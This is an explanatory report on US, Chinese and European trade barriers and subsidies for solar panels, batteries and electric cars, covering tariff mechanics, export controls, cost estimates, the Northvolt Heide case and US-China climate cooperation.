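Few of the cheap panels that reached Pakistan and South Africa could have entered the United States on the same terms. The United States first imposed duties on Chinese panels in 2012. Since then it has extended them to more countries and products, and China has limited exports of the minerals and know-how that foreign factories need. Rivalry explains these barriers better than it explains China's factories, although the first American duties arose from an ordinary commercial complaint.

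### How tariffs and export controls work

An importer pays a tariff at the border and usually tries to pass it on to customers. American law provides several kinds of tariff, and the government must justify each differently.

| Tariff | What the government must find | Which imports pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-dumping duty | Foreign companies sell below their home price or cost, injuring an American industry | Goods from named countries, at company-specific rates |
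| Countervailing duty | A foreign government subsidises the goods, injuring an American industry | Goods from named countries, at company-specific rates |
| Safeguard (Section 201) | A surge of imports seriously injures an American industry, even if nobody acted unfairly | Goods from almost all countries |
| Section 301 tariff | A foreign government's unfair policies burden American commerce | Goods from named countries |
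| Section 232 tariff | Imports threaten national security | Goods the president selects |

The rate of an anti-dumping duty is

(normal value − export price) / export price.

Normal value is usually what the exporter charges at home. The Commerce Department does not trust Chinese domestic prices, so for China it estimates the value from costs in another country. If it decides that a panel is worth 20 cents a watt and the exporter sells it for 10, the antidumping duty is 100 percent. Choosing a different comparison country can lead to a very different rate. A countervailing duty is meant to cancel a subsidy, so a 2-cent-a-watt subsidy on the same panel would lead to a 20 percent duty.

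China's export controls mostly work through licences. A company that wants to ship graphite abroad must tell the Ministry of Commerce who will use it and for what. Officials can approve the shipment, refuse it or delay their answer, which lets Beijing put pressure on one country or industry without announcing an embargo.

### American barriers since 2012

The first American trade case over Chinese solar cells began in 2011 with a complaint from the US subsidiary of SolarWorld, a German company that made panels in Oregon. In late 2012 the Commerce Department set anti-dumping duties of 18 to 250 percent on the cells and countervailing duties of about 15 percent. Chinese companies avoided the duties by putting Taiwanese cells into their panels, until a second case extended duties to those panels in early 2015. Many of the companies then opened factories in Southeast Asia.

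China retaliated against American duties on solar panels with duties of up to 57 percent on American polysilicon. The Norwegian company REC Silicon lost its main market and stopped production at its plant in Washington State in 2019. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives Into the United States* (2026) attributes the fall in America's share of world polysilicon capacity, from 50 percent in 2005 to less than 2 percent in 2024, to foreign industrial policies. China's retaliation also contributed to the fall.

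In 2018 President Trump put a safeguard tariff on solar cells and panels from nearly all countries, starting at 30 percent. President Biden extended it at lower rates, and it expired in February 2026. Trump also put a 25 percent Section 301 tariff on many Chinese goods, including solar cells and electric cars. In 2024 Biden raised the rate to 50 percent for solar cells and 100 percent for electric cars. The car tariff was a precaution. Americans bought hardly any electric cars made in China, but BYD was selling a small one there for about $10,000.

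In 2025 the Commerce Department set combined duties of about 42 percent on Jinko's solar products from Malaysia, 375 percent on Trina's from Thailand and more than 3,500 percent on those of some Cambodian producers that had stopped cooperating with the investigation. Orders shifted to other countries, and new cases followed. SMM's *Tariffs Mount, Market Access Tightens* reports that in September 2026 the department calculated dumping margins of 123 percent for India, 94 percent for Indonesia and 65 percent for Laos. Permanent duties also required a finding of injury by the US International Trade Commission, which had scheduled a vote for October.

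Imposing duties on one country after another as factories moved had limits, and in August 2026 Trump used Section 232 instead. His proclamation set a 15 percent duty on most solar products and minimum import prices for all of them, starting on 4 December. Its stated rationale is that chip factories need a secure supply of polysilicon. Chip-grade material makes up only 2.4 percent of world polysilicon output, so American producers need solar customers to reach an efficient scale. That reasoning is plausible, but White & Case's *President Trump orders tariffs and price floors in polysilicon Section 232 action* (2026) notes that solar components are the only downstream products the tariffs cover. Solar developers are therefore paying for a policy whose main stated purpose is to secure the chip supply.

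The latest proposal goes beyond China and clean technology. On 25 November USTR (2026), the office that runs American trade policy, found that manufacturing overcapacity in 14 economies burdened US commerce. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that the resulting tariffs would help replace those the Supreme Court struck down in February. Chinese goods would generally be taxed at 20 percent on top of the older Section 301 tariffs, and at up to 40 percent if China does not address the complaints, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026). The rate for the European Union and Japan would be 15 percent. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, expects the tariffs to hurt American efforts against overcapacity. Joint pressure on Beijing would need support from some of the governments whose exports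 Washington now proposes to tax.

In 2012 SolarWorld had to prove injury, and the duty was based on a calculation, though a debatable one. Under Section 232, the president can choose the rate once the commerce secretary finds a threat to national security. As security has replaced injury as the justification, tariff rates have come to depend less on evidence about any particular industry.

### Europe's duties and the WTO

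The European Union tried minimum prices long before the United States did. From 2013, Chinese panel makers could avoid European duties by charging at least an agreed price, initially €0.56 a watt. The EU let the system lapse in 2018. Solar installations roughly doubled the next year, though falling world prices and upcoming deadlines for renewable-energy targets also contributed.

The EU imposed countervailing duties on Chinese-made electric cars in October 2024, after investigating Chinese subsidies. The duties ranged from 7.8 percent for Tesla's Shanghai factory to 35.3 percent for SAIC, with BYD at 17 percent, on top of the usual 10 percent tariff. Rhodium Group had calculated that keeping out a company like BYD would take duties of 40 to 50 percent, so the EU reduced the Chinese companies' advantage without closing its market. The duties do not cover plug-in hybrids, and Chinese companies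 began selling more of those in Europe. Hybrids also burn petrol, so the exemption reduces the climate benefit.

Talks on replacing the duties with minimum prices resumed in 2025. The European Commission published guidance for minimum-price offers in January 2026. In February it accepted one from Volkswagen for a Cupra model made in China. Buyers pay more under either system. The extra money from a duty goes to the EU budget, but under a minimum price the exporter keeps it and can spend it on developing its next car.

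In 2024 Canada matched the American tariff of 100 percent on Chinese electric cars, and China responded with duties on Canadian farm products. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a tariff of 6.1 percent in return for lower Chinese duties on canola.

Governments can challenge such barriers at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2013 Japan and the EU won a case over Ontario's policy of paying above-market prices for solar and wind power only if the equipment was partly local, and the province dropped the condition. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The United States did this in 2020 after losing a case about the first Section 301 tariffs, and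 China did it in 2021 after losing one about the solar safeguard. In January 2026 a panel largely accepted China's complaint that IRA credits favouring American equipment broke WTO rules. China has also challenged the EU's car duties.

### China's controls and the truce of 2025

In August 2023, China began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, which are used in chips and some solar cells. The table lists the controls most relevant to clean technology.

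| Start | What China restricted | Use in clean technology | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium | Some solar cells | In force |
| December 2023 | Graphite | Battery anodes | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, stricter checks on graphite | Some solar cells, battery anodes | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
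| April 2025 | Seven rare earths | Magnets in car motors and wind turbines | In force |
| July 2025 | Technology for battery cathodes and lithium processing | Batteries | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some battery and graphite materials, foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Magnets and batteries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's most severe restrictions followed American trade measures. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely saw the December 2024 ban on mineral exports as retaliation for tighter American limits on chip exports, and that the rare-earth licensing requirement of April 2025 came as tensions rose over Trump's global tariffs. The licensing requirement soon caused shortages. In May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets, and Suzuki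 stopped making one of its cars in Japan.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea in October 2025. China suspended its newest export controls for a year, and the United States dropped a threatened 100 percent tariff. According to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), the deal also provided for general licences, which would let American customers buy gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite without a separate application for each shipment. China kept its April 2025 licensing requirements for rare earths. These cover dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

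China temporarily extended the suspension when it was due to expire in November 2026. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November the ministry extended the pause on the October 2025 controls by two months. On 24 November it did the same for the suspended ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that China had extended a suspension of restrictions aimed at the United States but had not eliminated its system of controls. The next day the United States proposed its overcapacity tariffs.

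A battery factory takes years to build, so its owners can learn little from a two-month extension about whether they will be able to buy Chinese graphite. Beijing may also tighten its restrictions on technology exports. According to UA.News' *Chinese solar cell exports rose 21% in October* (2026), China has proposed limits on exporting the technology for making polysilicon, wafers and high-efficiency cells, the stages of production the United States most wants to rebuild.

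### What a panel tariff adds to a solar farm

American solar farms completed in 2024 cost an average of $1.22 per watt of panel capacity, according to *Utility-Scale Solar* (2025) from Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory. PV Tech's *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%* gives the median price of imported panels as $0.27 a watt before the August proclamation and $0.38 for panels bought since then for delivery after 4 December. China's export price for panels was $0.106 a watt in mid-November, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026).

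The minimum price for panels is also $0.38. Hunton's *US Imposes New Tariffs and Minimum Import Prices on Polysilicon* (2026) explains how it works. The importer must certify that the first independent sale in the United States will be at or above the minimum, or that a contract from before the proclamation fixed the price. Without that paperwork, the importer pays an extra $0.38 a watt. With it, the importer pays the gap between the panel's declared value and the minimum, plus 15 percent of the declared value. If that value is v dollars a watt, the panel costs

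v + (0.38 − v) + 0.15v = 0.38 + 0.15v.

If a foreign manufacturer cuts its price from 27 cents to 17, an American buyer saves only 1.5 cents. Unless the government lowers the minimum price, Americans will gain almost nothing as foreign manufacturers gain experience and cut their costs further.

The minimum price also matters more than the percentage tariffs, which attract most of the attention. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Polysilicon Under Pressure* (2026) warns that combined duties on Chinese solar products could exceed 65 percent. A 65 percent duty would add about 7 cents to a panel worth 10.6 cents, while the minimum price adds more than 27 cents.

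The next table shows the effect on a farm whose other costs are $0.95 a watt, the Berkeley Lab average minus $0.27 for panels.

| Panels | Panel cost per watt | Farm cost per watt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported before August 2026 | $0.27 | $1.22 | None |
| Bought since August for later delivery | $0.38 | $1.33 | +9% |
| Declared at $0.27, with the new duty and minimum price | $0.42 | $1.37 | +12% |
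| At the Chinese export price, without duties or shipping | $0.11 | $1.06 | −13% |

If each watt of panels generates 1.6 kilowatt-hours a year and investors need to recover 7 percent of the construction cost annually, an extra $0.11 a watt adds about $4.80 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. The investment bank Roth Capital reached a similar result, $4 to $5, according to the German investor article *Solarzölle* (2026). The $4.80 is about 8 percent of the average cost of American solar power without tax credits, which PV Tech's *US utility PV up 56% in 2024* (2025) puts at $60 per megawatt-hour.

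Factors other than tariffs also raise the cost of solar power. The same PV Tech article reports that the cost of solar power rose 13 percent in 2024, while the cost of building a solar farm rose only about 1 percent, so most of that year's increase must have come from something other than construction costs, such as financing or lower output. pv magazine's *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, Lazard says* (2026) lists tariffs alongside interest rates, capital costs and supply-chain problems as causes of this year's smaller rise.

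### Who paid, and what happened to jobs

American buyers seem to be paying for the August measures. American prices rose between July and August while most types of panel became cheaper in Europe, so a worldwide shortage cannot explain the difference. The president of Anza, which supplied the price data, also attributes the increase to the new rules.

Earlier tariffs also reduced the use of solar power. In *The Incidence of the U.S.-China Solar Trade War*, Sébastien Houde and Wenjun Wang modelled sales from manufacturers to installers and from installers to American households. They estimated that demand between 2012 and 2018 would have been about 17 percent higher without the tariffs. Their model covers home solar, so the effect on large solar farms may have differed.

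In 2019 the Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA), an American trade group, estimated that the safeguard tariff would reduce employment by 62,000 jobs and installations by 10.5 gigawatts between 2017 and 2021. SEIA was campaigning against the tariff, and its figures depend on a forecast of the market without the tariff. Losses in both are still believable, because only about one in seven American solar workers had a manufacturing job at the time, and many of the others installed panels that the tariff made more expensive.

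The largest estimate of the savings at stake comes from *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, by Helveston, He and Davidson (*Nature*, 2022). They used data from the United States, Germany and China to estimate how panel prices fall as installations accumulate and silicon gets cheaper. They then modelled a scenario in which each country, starting in 2008, gradually switched over ten years to panels from its own manufacturers, who learned only from their home market.

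| Country | Savings from global supply chains, 2008–2020 | Panel price in 2020 without them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $24 billion | 107% higher |
| Germany | $7 billion | 83% higher |
| China | $36 billion | 54% higher |

If countries made the same switch after 2020, panels would cost 20 to 25 percent more in 2030 than with global supply chains. The difference is smaller than in the past because each country now has more experience of its own.

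These figures measure the value of an open market, not the cost of the tariffs that governments imposed. They may also be too high, because the study assumes that knowledge stays within national borders. If both governments allowed it, American manufacturers could learn from Chinese equipment, as Chinese manufacturers once did from German machinery. China's proposed limits on solar technology would make the assumption more realistic.

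### Whether the insurance is worth its price

Supporters can accept all these costs and still defend the barriers as insurance. The rare-earth shortages of 2025 showed that China will restrict supplies during a dispute and that factories can stop within weeks. War or an accident could also close China's ports. Private companies have little reason to pay for a second source of supply that would mostly benefit others.

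American solar manufacturing is an incomplete alternative to Chinese supply. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026) puts the country's panel-making capacity at about 66 gigawatts a year, and SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q2 2026* (2026) says production reached about 70 percent of 2025 installations. But the White House acknowledges that the country imports virtually all its wafers and cells. China held 95 percent of the world's polysilicon capacity in 2025, according to S&P Global. If China stopped supplying these inputs and no one else could fill the gap, many American panel factories would soon have to stop production.

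Tariffs alone were not enough to get those factories built either. In 2022, after ten years of duties, the United States could make less than 10 gigawatts of solar panels a year, and most of the growth in capacity came after the IRA began paying manufacturers. The tariffs probably helped, since a subsidy of 7 cents a watt would hardly have been enough on its own against Chinese panels selling for 10.6 cents.

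The political argument for tariffs is that voters will not accept a transition that closes local factories and sends the work to China. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson, 2024) compared American regions with different exposure to the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. The tariffs did not raise employment in the protected industries, and foreign retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Even so, people in protected regions became more likely to vote for Trump. Tariffs can therefore win votes without saving jobs, but those votes went to the party that later cut the clean-energy credits. Congress also ended the electric-car credit while the 100 percent tariff on Chinese cars was in force. In Germany, most solar-panel makers closed in the 2010s, but support for solar power survived.

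Americans installed 43.2 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review*. An extra $0.11 a watt on that amount comes to about $4.8 billion a year, which is the price of the insurance to compare with the risk. Buyers of American panels pay more too, because domestic manufacturers can raise their prices when imports become more expensive.

If a cut-off stopped all installations for a year, the missing panels would have generated about 69 billion kilowatt-hours annually. Gas plants, if they filled the gap, might burn $2.4 billion of fuel and emit 28 million tonnes of CO2. With the CO2 valued at $100 a tonne, the total loss is about $5.2 billion. Even if the tariffs prevented all of that loss, they would cover their cost only if a cut-off happened nine years in ten. If idle workers and higher electricity prices doubled the loss, a cut-off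 would still have to happen almost every other year.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the tariffs. Part of the $4.8 billion goes to the Treasury and to American manufacturers, so the country loses less than solar buyers do. A cut-off lasting several years would also cost far more than several one-year interruptions, because the shortage of panels would accumulate. But there are cheaper kinds of protection, such as a stockpile. At the Chinese export price, a year's supply of panels would be a one-time cost of about $4.6 billion, before shipping and storage, and the government could replace the stock gradually by selling the older panels to developers.

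The case for insuring against a supply cutoff is much stronger for minerals than for solar panels. A car needs only a small amount of rare earths, but a factory cannot finish the car without them, so a modest stockpile or a costly second supplier can prevent a large loss. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, a minimum price for its output. A tariff on solar panels does not protect against a mineral shortage, and it may make one more likely if Beijing responds with more mineral controls.

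A better test would be whether the solar supply chain works without China. If American and allied factories could supply every stage from polysilicon to finished panels, and their prices kept moving closer to Chinese ones, buyers would get real security for the extra cost, which might eventually disappear. If the factories still needed Chinese wafers, or closed whenever trade protection lapsed, buyers would be paying more for a supply that still wasn't secure. SEIA's forecast for American installations from 2026 to 2031 rose by 1.2 percent in the quarter of the August proclamation, but many developers had already started projects to qualify for expiring tax credits. The effect of higher panel prices should become clearer once those projects are finished.

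## The subsidy race between the United States and Europe

A supply chain that works without China would need allied factories as well as American ones, but the IRA treated most allies as competitors. Its credit for new electric cars excluded every car built outside North America, including those from both China and Germany.

### Europe's objections and the American concessions

European governments had urged the United States for years to do more about climate change, so they could hardly oppose the law outright. In *Industrial policy for electric vehicle supply chains and the US-EU fight*, Bown (2023) writes that the EU celebrated the new climate policy but objected to its "Buy American" incentives. One of the main complaints was the car credit, because an American could get up to $7,500 for buying a Volkswagen built in Tennessee but nothing for the same model built in Germany. The European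 Commission, the EU's executive body, pointed out that American-made cars could still benefit from European purchase subsidies, according to *US purchase incentives for electric vehicles hindering EU competitiveness*, a statement from the car-parts lobby CLEPA.

On 25 October 2022, American and European officials launched a task force on the Inflation Reduction Act. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Launch of the US-EU Task* (2022) describes it as a forum for "opportunities and concerns for EU producers". The Czech minister quoted in Fortune's *Europeans furious about Joe Biden's Inflation Reduction Act are threatening a trade* (2022) hoped that Washington would treat the EU like Canada and Mexico, whose factories qualified under the law. On 4 December the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned that the law could cause unfair competition and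 close markets, according to Thomson Reuters' *US, EU hope to hash out electric vehicle credit tiff*. Ministers from both sides met the next day, but CLEPA saw no tangible American commitments.

The Biden administration could not rewrite the law without Congress, so it made its concessions through tax guidance. On 29 December the Treasury announced that a car leased to a private driver counted as a commercial vehicle. This loophole made cars assembled in Germany eligible for the tax credit if they were leased. It gave European carmakers much of what they wanted, but Joe Manchin protested.

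The concession on minerals achieved less. European minerals did not count towards the credit for new cars, because the EU had no free trade agreement with the United States. In March 2023 the Treasury proposed to accept narrower agreements on critical minerals as well, and Japan signed one that month. Biden and von der Leyen agreed to negotiate one for the EU, but the two sides never concluded it. Even a signed deal would have helped only Europe's mines and refineries, because cars assembled in Europe would still have been ineligible under the assembly rule.

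### Europe's answer

The Commission presented its Green Deal Industrial Plan on 1 February 2023. The plan promised faster permits, easier funding, training for workers and more trade agreements. It contained little new EU money, so national governments would have to pay for most of the subsidies.

EU law normally restricts such subsidies, because a rich member state could use them to draw factories away from a poorer one. In March 2023 the Commission relaxed the rules until the end of 2025. Governments could now cover 15 percent of the cost of a clean-technology factory, up to €150 million, and more in poorer regions. A "matching" clause allowed larger sums when a company might otherwise build outside Europe. Suppose a foreign government offers a subsidy S, and the plant would earn A more in Europe than abroad before any subsidy. The company then needs

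S − A

to prefer Europe. The clause limited aid to this amount or to S, whichever was lower. The plant also had to be in a region that qualified for regional aid, or be part of a project spanning at least three member states.

Some smaller countries feared they could not afford to compete. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, told finance ministers in January 2023 that Germany and France accounted for 77 percent of the aid approved under the earlier crisis rules. A year later the Commission approved a €2.9 billion French scheme for factories making batteries, solar panels, wind turbines and heat pumps, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Statement by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the approval of two State aid*.

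The Net-Zero Industry Act, in force since June 2024, set a goal for European factories to be able to make 40 percent of the clean technology the EU needs each year by 2030. It set deadlines for issuing permits. It also required governments to consider more than price in part of their renewable-energy auctions, including how much a bid depended on a single foreign supplier. But it offered manufacturers no equivalent of the American payment for each battery or panel sold.

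### The battery plant at Heide

Northvolt, a Swedish start-up that many Europeans hoped would rival Asian battery makers, announced in March 2022 that it would build a plant near Heide in northern Germany. After the IRA passed, it considered building in the United States instead. It stayed with Heide after the German government pledged in May 2023 to match the American offer, according to Power Technology. The Commission approved the aid in January 2024, which Euronews (2024) reports was the first use of the matching clause.

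Germany's aid to Northvolt consisted of a €700 million grant and a €202 million guarantee for a plant costing about €2.5 billion. The federal government was to pay about €564 million of the grant and the state government the rest, according to Battery-News' *EU Approves German Aid for Northvolt*. The plant would make 60 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, enough for 800,000 to 1 million cars. The Commission concluded that Northvolt would have built the plant in the United States without the aid, according to ChemXplore's *German state aid Northvolt construction battery production plant Heide Germany*, which reproduces the announcement of the decision.

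Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, gave a different reason. Germany Trade & Invest, the government's investment agency, quotes him as saying that Northvolt had looked all over Europe and chosen Heide mainly for its green electricity. Both accounts could be true, since wind power may explain why Northvolt chose Heide over other European sites, and the aid may explain why it chose Europe over the United States.

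The American offer was potentially much larger. A plant of the same size in the United States, running at full output from 2029 and selling modules made from its own cells, would have earned $2.7 billion that year at the IRA's original rates. With the phase-out over the next three years, the total would have reached

$2.7 billion × (1 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25) = $6.75 billion.

If €902 million was enough to change Northvolt's mind, Heide must have had other advantages worth billions, or the company must have heavily discounted the American money. It had good reason to, because the American credit paid only for batteries it made and sold.

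Northvolt struggled to make them. In early 2024 it raised a $5 billion loan package, according to Fastmarkets' *Northvolt to shift development of lithium-metal batteries to Sweden*, and in March it began construction at Heide. But its first factory, at Skellefteå in northern Sweden, produced far less than planned, a problem that more aid for Heide would not have solved. BMW cancelled an order worth about €2 billion that June. Northvolt sought protection from its creditors in an American court in November 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

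The German subsidiary survived because the federal and state governments kept it going. Each government guaranteed half of a €600 million convertible loan (one the lender can exchange for shares) from the state development bank KfW, and they lost money on it. MOPO's *Lyten bekennt sich zur Übernahme von Northvolt-Baustelle* reports that they recovered €153 million and that a buyer is expected to pay about €60 million for the site. That would leave taxpayers with a loss of about €387 million. The company seems never to have received the €700 million grant. An American-style credit would have cost taxpayers nothing at Heide, since the plant has not made any batteries.

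The buyer is Lyten, a Californian battery company that agreed in August 2025 to buy Northvolt's remaining Swedish and German sites. It completed the Swedish purchase in February 2026 and planned to hire more than 600 people in Sweden within a year, according to Electrek's *Lyten completes takeover of Northvolt battery sites in Sweden* (2026). Its plans for Heide are much smaller than Northvolt's.

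| | Northvolt's plan | Lyten's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per year | 60 gigawatt-hours | 15 gigawatt-hours |
| Jobs | 3,000 | About 1,000 |
| Start of production | 2026 | By 2028 |
| Main customers | Makers of electric cars | Defence, grid storage and vehicle makers |

The capacity figure comes from Fastmarkets' *Lithium battery maker Lyten buys further Northvolt assets in Europe*, the jobs figure from taz's *Nach Northvolt-Pleite* and the date from electrive's *Germany* (2026). Lyten also wants a data centre on the site and told taz that it expected to use private capital. It had hoped to sign the purchase contract by the end of September 2026, but in mid-October the parties were still settling legal and commercial details, according to finanzen.at's *SPD fordert mehr Einsatz für Pläne des US-Batterieherstellers Lyten* (2026).

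### When a subsidy adds a factory

Suppose that a company will build one battery plant whatever governments do, and that the United States and the EU are equally good places for it. The plant is worth 6 units to its host in jobs, taxes and security, and the subsidy costs 2. If both governments offer the subsidy, or neither does, each has an even chance of getting the plant. The table shows their expected gains, with the American gain first.

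| | EU offers aid | EU offers none |
|---|---|---|
| **US offers aid** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **US offers none** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Each government does better by offering aid, whatever the other does, so both offer it and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither did. The company's owners collect the difference, and the world gets no more batteries than it would have without the subsidy.

Now suppose that no plant is profitable without a subsidy, but that either government can make a new one profitable on its own territory by paying 2 units. Suppose also that each new plant is worth 1 unit to the other side because it makes batteries cheaper.

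| | EU offers aid | EU offers none |
|---|---|---|
| **US offers aid** | 5, 5 | 4, 1 |
| **US offers none** | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both governments still offer aid, but this time the aid leaves them better off. Cheaper batteries can also cut emissions if they lead people to buy more electric cars or store more solar power.

Any one plant has little effect on prices. If an extra plant raises cumulative world battery production by 1 percent, costs fall by only 0.14 to 0.28 percent at the learning rates of 9.2 and 18 percent given earlier. Every battery buyer benefits, so even a small fall can be worth a lot in total. The benefit disappears if the subsidised plant merely takes customers from another one, because cumulative production is then no higher than it would have been without the plant.

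Heide fits the first table because Northvolt had planned the plant before the IRA existed, and the two governments were competing over where it would go. The outcome was worse than in the table, since Germany lost money and got no factory.

At least part of the American boom after 2022 fits the second table better. Spending on clean-technology factories roughly quadrupled in two years, and probably not all of it went to plants that companies would otherwise have built in Europe or Asia. But much of the new factories' output would replace Chinese batteries, so they probably did more for security of supply than for prices or emissions. The same applies to European plants built with ordinary aid.

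### European support after the American cuts

The 2025 cuts made the United States less attractive to battery makers, but the credit for making batteries survived, so the pressure on Europe eased without disappearing.

European support does not seem to have weakened. In June 2025, shortly before Trump signed the cuts, the Commission adopted new state-aid rules that run until the end of 2030. It approved a €3 billion German scheme under these rules in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission Approves German Federal Regime Under Clean Industrial Deal State Aid* (2026). The scheme limits aid to 15 percent of a project's eligible costs and €150 million. That is a smaller share than the 36 percent of costs covered by Northvolt's package, but the new limits are about the same as the ordinary ones of 2023.

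Investment is harder to judge. S&P Global (2026) expects Europe's capacity to make electric-car batteries to grow by 31 percent a year from 2025 and reach nearly 950 gigawatt-hours in 2030, which implies about 246 gigawatt-hours in 2025 (950 / 1.31⁵). Northvolt's history is a reason to be cautious about planned capacity.

Individual projects show no clear change in 2025. The battery maker ACC paused plants in Germany and Italy in 2024, a year before Congress cut American subsidies, and Porsche gave up its plans to make batteries shortly after the cuts. In November 2025, Stellantis and the Chinese company CATL began building a €4.1 billion battery plant in Spain that they had announced the previous year. A few projects are weaker evidence than annual investment totals, but these suggest that weak demand, production problems and Chinese competition mattered more than the American cuts.

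By then European policy was also turning to rules about where goods came from. On 4 March 2026 the Commission proposed the Industrial Accelerator Act, after weeks of delay according to IO+'s *Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026). To qualify for public purchasing and financial support, electric cars would have to meet "Made in EU" rules, which require assembly in the EU and minimum shares of European parts (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The same rules would apply to small electric cars that earn "super-credits", which help a manufacturer meet its CO2 target. International Fleet World's *EU proposes Industrial Accelerator Act to spur ‘Made in Europe’ clean tech* puts the threshold at 70 percent local content at first, with a 50 percent requirement for critical components added three years later.

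The proposal closely resembles the American car credit that Europeans attacked in 2022. This time the complaint comes from Britain, whose car manufacturers' association said it was "gravely concerned". The proposal also contains a rule aimed more precisely at China, described in Fakti.bg's *EP to vote in December on “Made in Europe”*. Foreign investments of more than €100 million would face conditions on jobs, technology and local content if the investor's country held over 40 percent of world capacity in that industry, as China does in batteries and solar panels.

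Bruegel's *The flaws in the European Union's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026) calls for a clearer choice of sectors, criteria that comply with WTO rules and openness to foreign investment that adds value. In January 2026, a WTO panel ruled against the IRA's credits for American equipment, which strengthens the case for WTO-compliant criteria.

The Commission's version would let products from "trusted partners" count as European in some cases. A broad definition of that term would spare countries such as Britain and keep the restrictions mainly on China, while a narrow one would repeat the 2022 dispute with the roles reversed. EU ministers debated the act on 3 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December and must then agree on a text with the member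 states.

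## What became of climate cooperation between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments negotiated over climate change while they competed over factories. The talks have broken down three times, most recently when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Defenders of the talks say that rivalry deprived the world of finance, common standards and trust. Noah Gordon argued in IP Quarterly that the talks mattered less than many people thought, because each government set its policies for domestic reasons. Which view is right depends on what would have happened without each agreement.

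### Joint research

*U.S. and Chinese approaches to clean energy transition* (Leung, Fan and Yu, 2022) dates the two countries' energy agreements back to 1979. Cooperation grew in November 2009, when the governments signed seven clean-energy agreements, according to ChinaFile's *A Progress Report on U.S.-China Energy & Climate Change Cooperation*. Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao also announced a $150 million joint research programme, the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center. About 1,100 researchers worked on efficient buildings, cleaner vehicles and coal plants that capture their carbon.

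American agencies committed only about $97 million to clean-energy cooperation with China between 2008 and 2015, according to *U.S.-China Cooperation*, a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Companies invested almost 2,000 times as much in clean-technology factories in China in 2023 alone. GAO found that the cooperation had produced some results, but the main programmes had no targets to measure them against. Participants were also reluctant to share intellectual property, so commercial rivalry limited the research even when relations were good.

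The American researchers gained access to test facilities that the United States lacked, which they probably could not have arranged alone. But *Cooperating for the Climate*, an Asian Review of Books review of a book by Georgetown University professor Joanna Lewis, notes that she highlights no technological breakthroughs or commercial successes from such partnerships. In 2014 the governments extended the centre's work to 2020, according to HUST's *China-US Clean Energy Research Center (CERC)*. By the end of that term, federal climate cooperation with China had largely shut down.

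Ordinary business deals may have achieved more. CSIS's *Race Against Time* describes how the American start-up Innovalight used federal research money to develop a silicon ink that makes solar cells more efficient. It could not find investors for a factory at home, so the Chinese company JA Solar manufactured the improved cells. General Electric similarly relied on a company in Nanjing to mass-produce gearboxes for its wind turbines. The companies could make these deals without a summit, as long as their governments let them work together.

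### The 2014 announcement and the Paris Agreement

In November 2014, Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together. The United States would cut its greenhouse-gas emissions to 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025, and China's CO2 emissions would peak around 2030. Neither target seems to have changed emissions much. American emissions were still only about 20 percent below the 2005 level in 2024. China's have barely changed since early 2024 and may have peaked years ahead of the deadline. If so, cheap solar panels had more to do with it than the 2014 target.

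The announcement mattered more for its effect on other countries. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), American opponents of the Kyoto Protocol had objected that it set no limits for China and India. Once China published its own target alongside the American one, that objection lost much of its force, and other governments had a model for their own pledges. Lewis thinks the announcement prepared the way for the Paris Agreement a year later. Gordon, who doubts the value of most US-China talks, agrees.

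Even a modest contribution to Paris could be worth a lot. Suppose that the announcement raised the chance of an agreement by 20 percentage points, and that a quarter of the pledged cuts would not have happened without one. If the pledges lower global emissions in 2030 by 12 percent, the bottom of the range estimated for full compliance, the announcement's expected contribution is

0.20 × 0.25 × 12% = 0.6%

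of the world's emissions that year. The first two figures are guesses, and governments may not keep their pledges. But 0.6 percent would be roughly 300 million tonnes, somewhat more than the yearly saving that Lauri Myllyvirta attributes to all the clean technology China exported in 2024.

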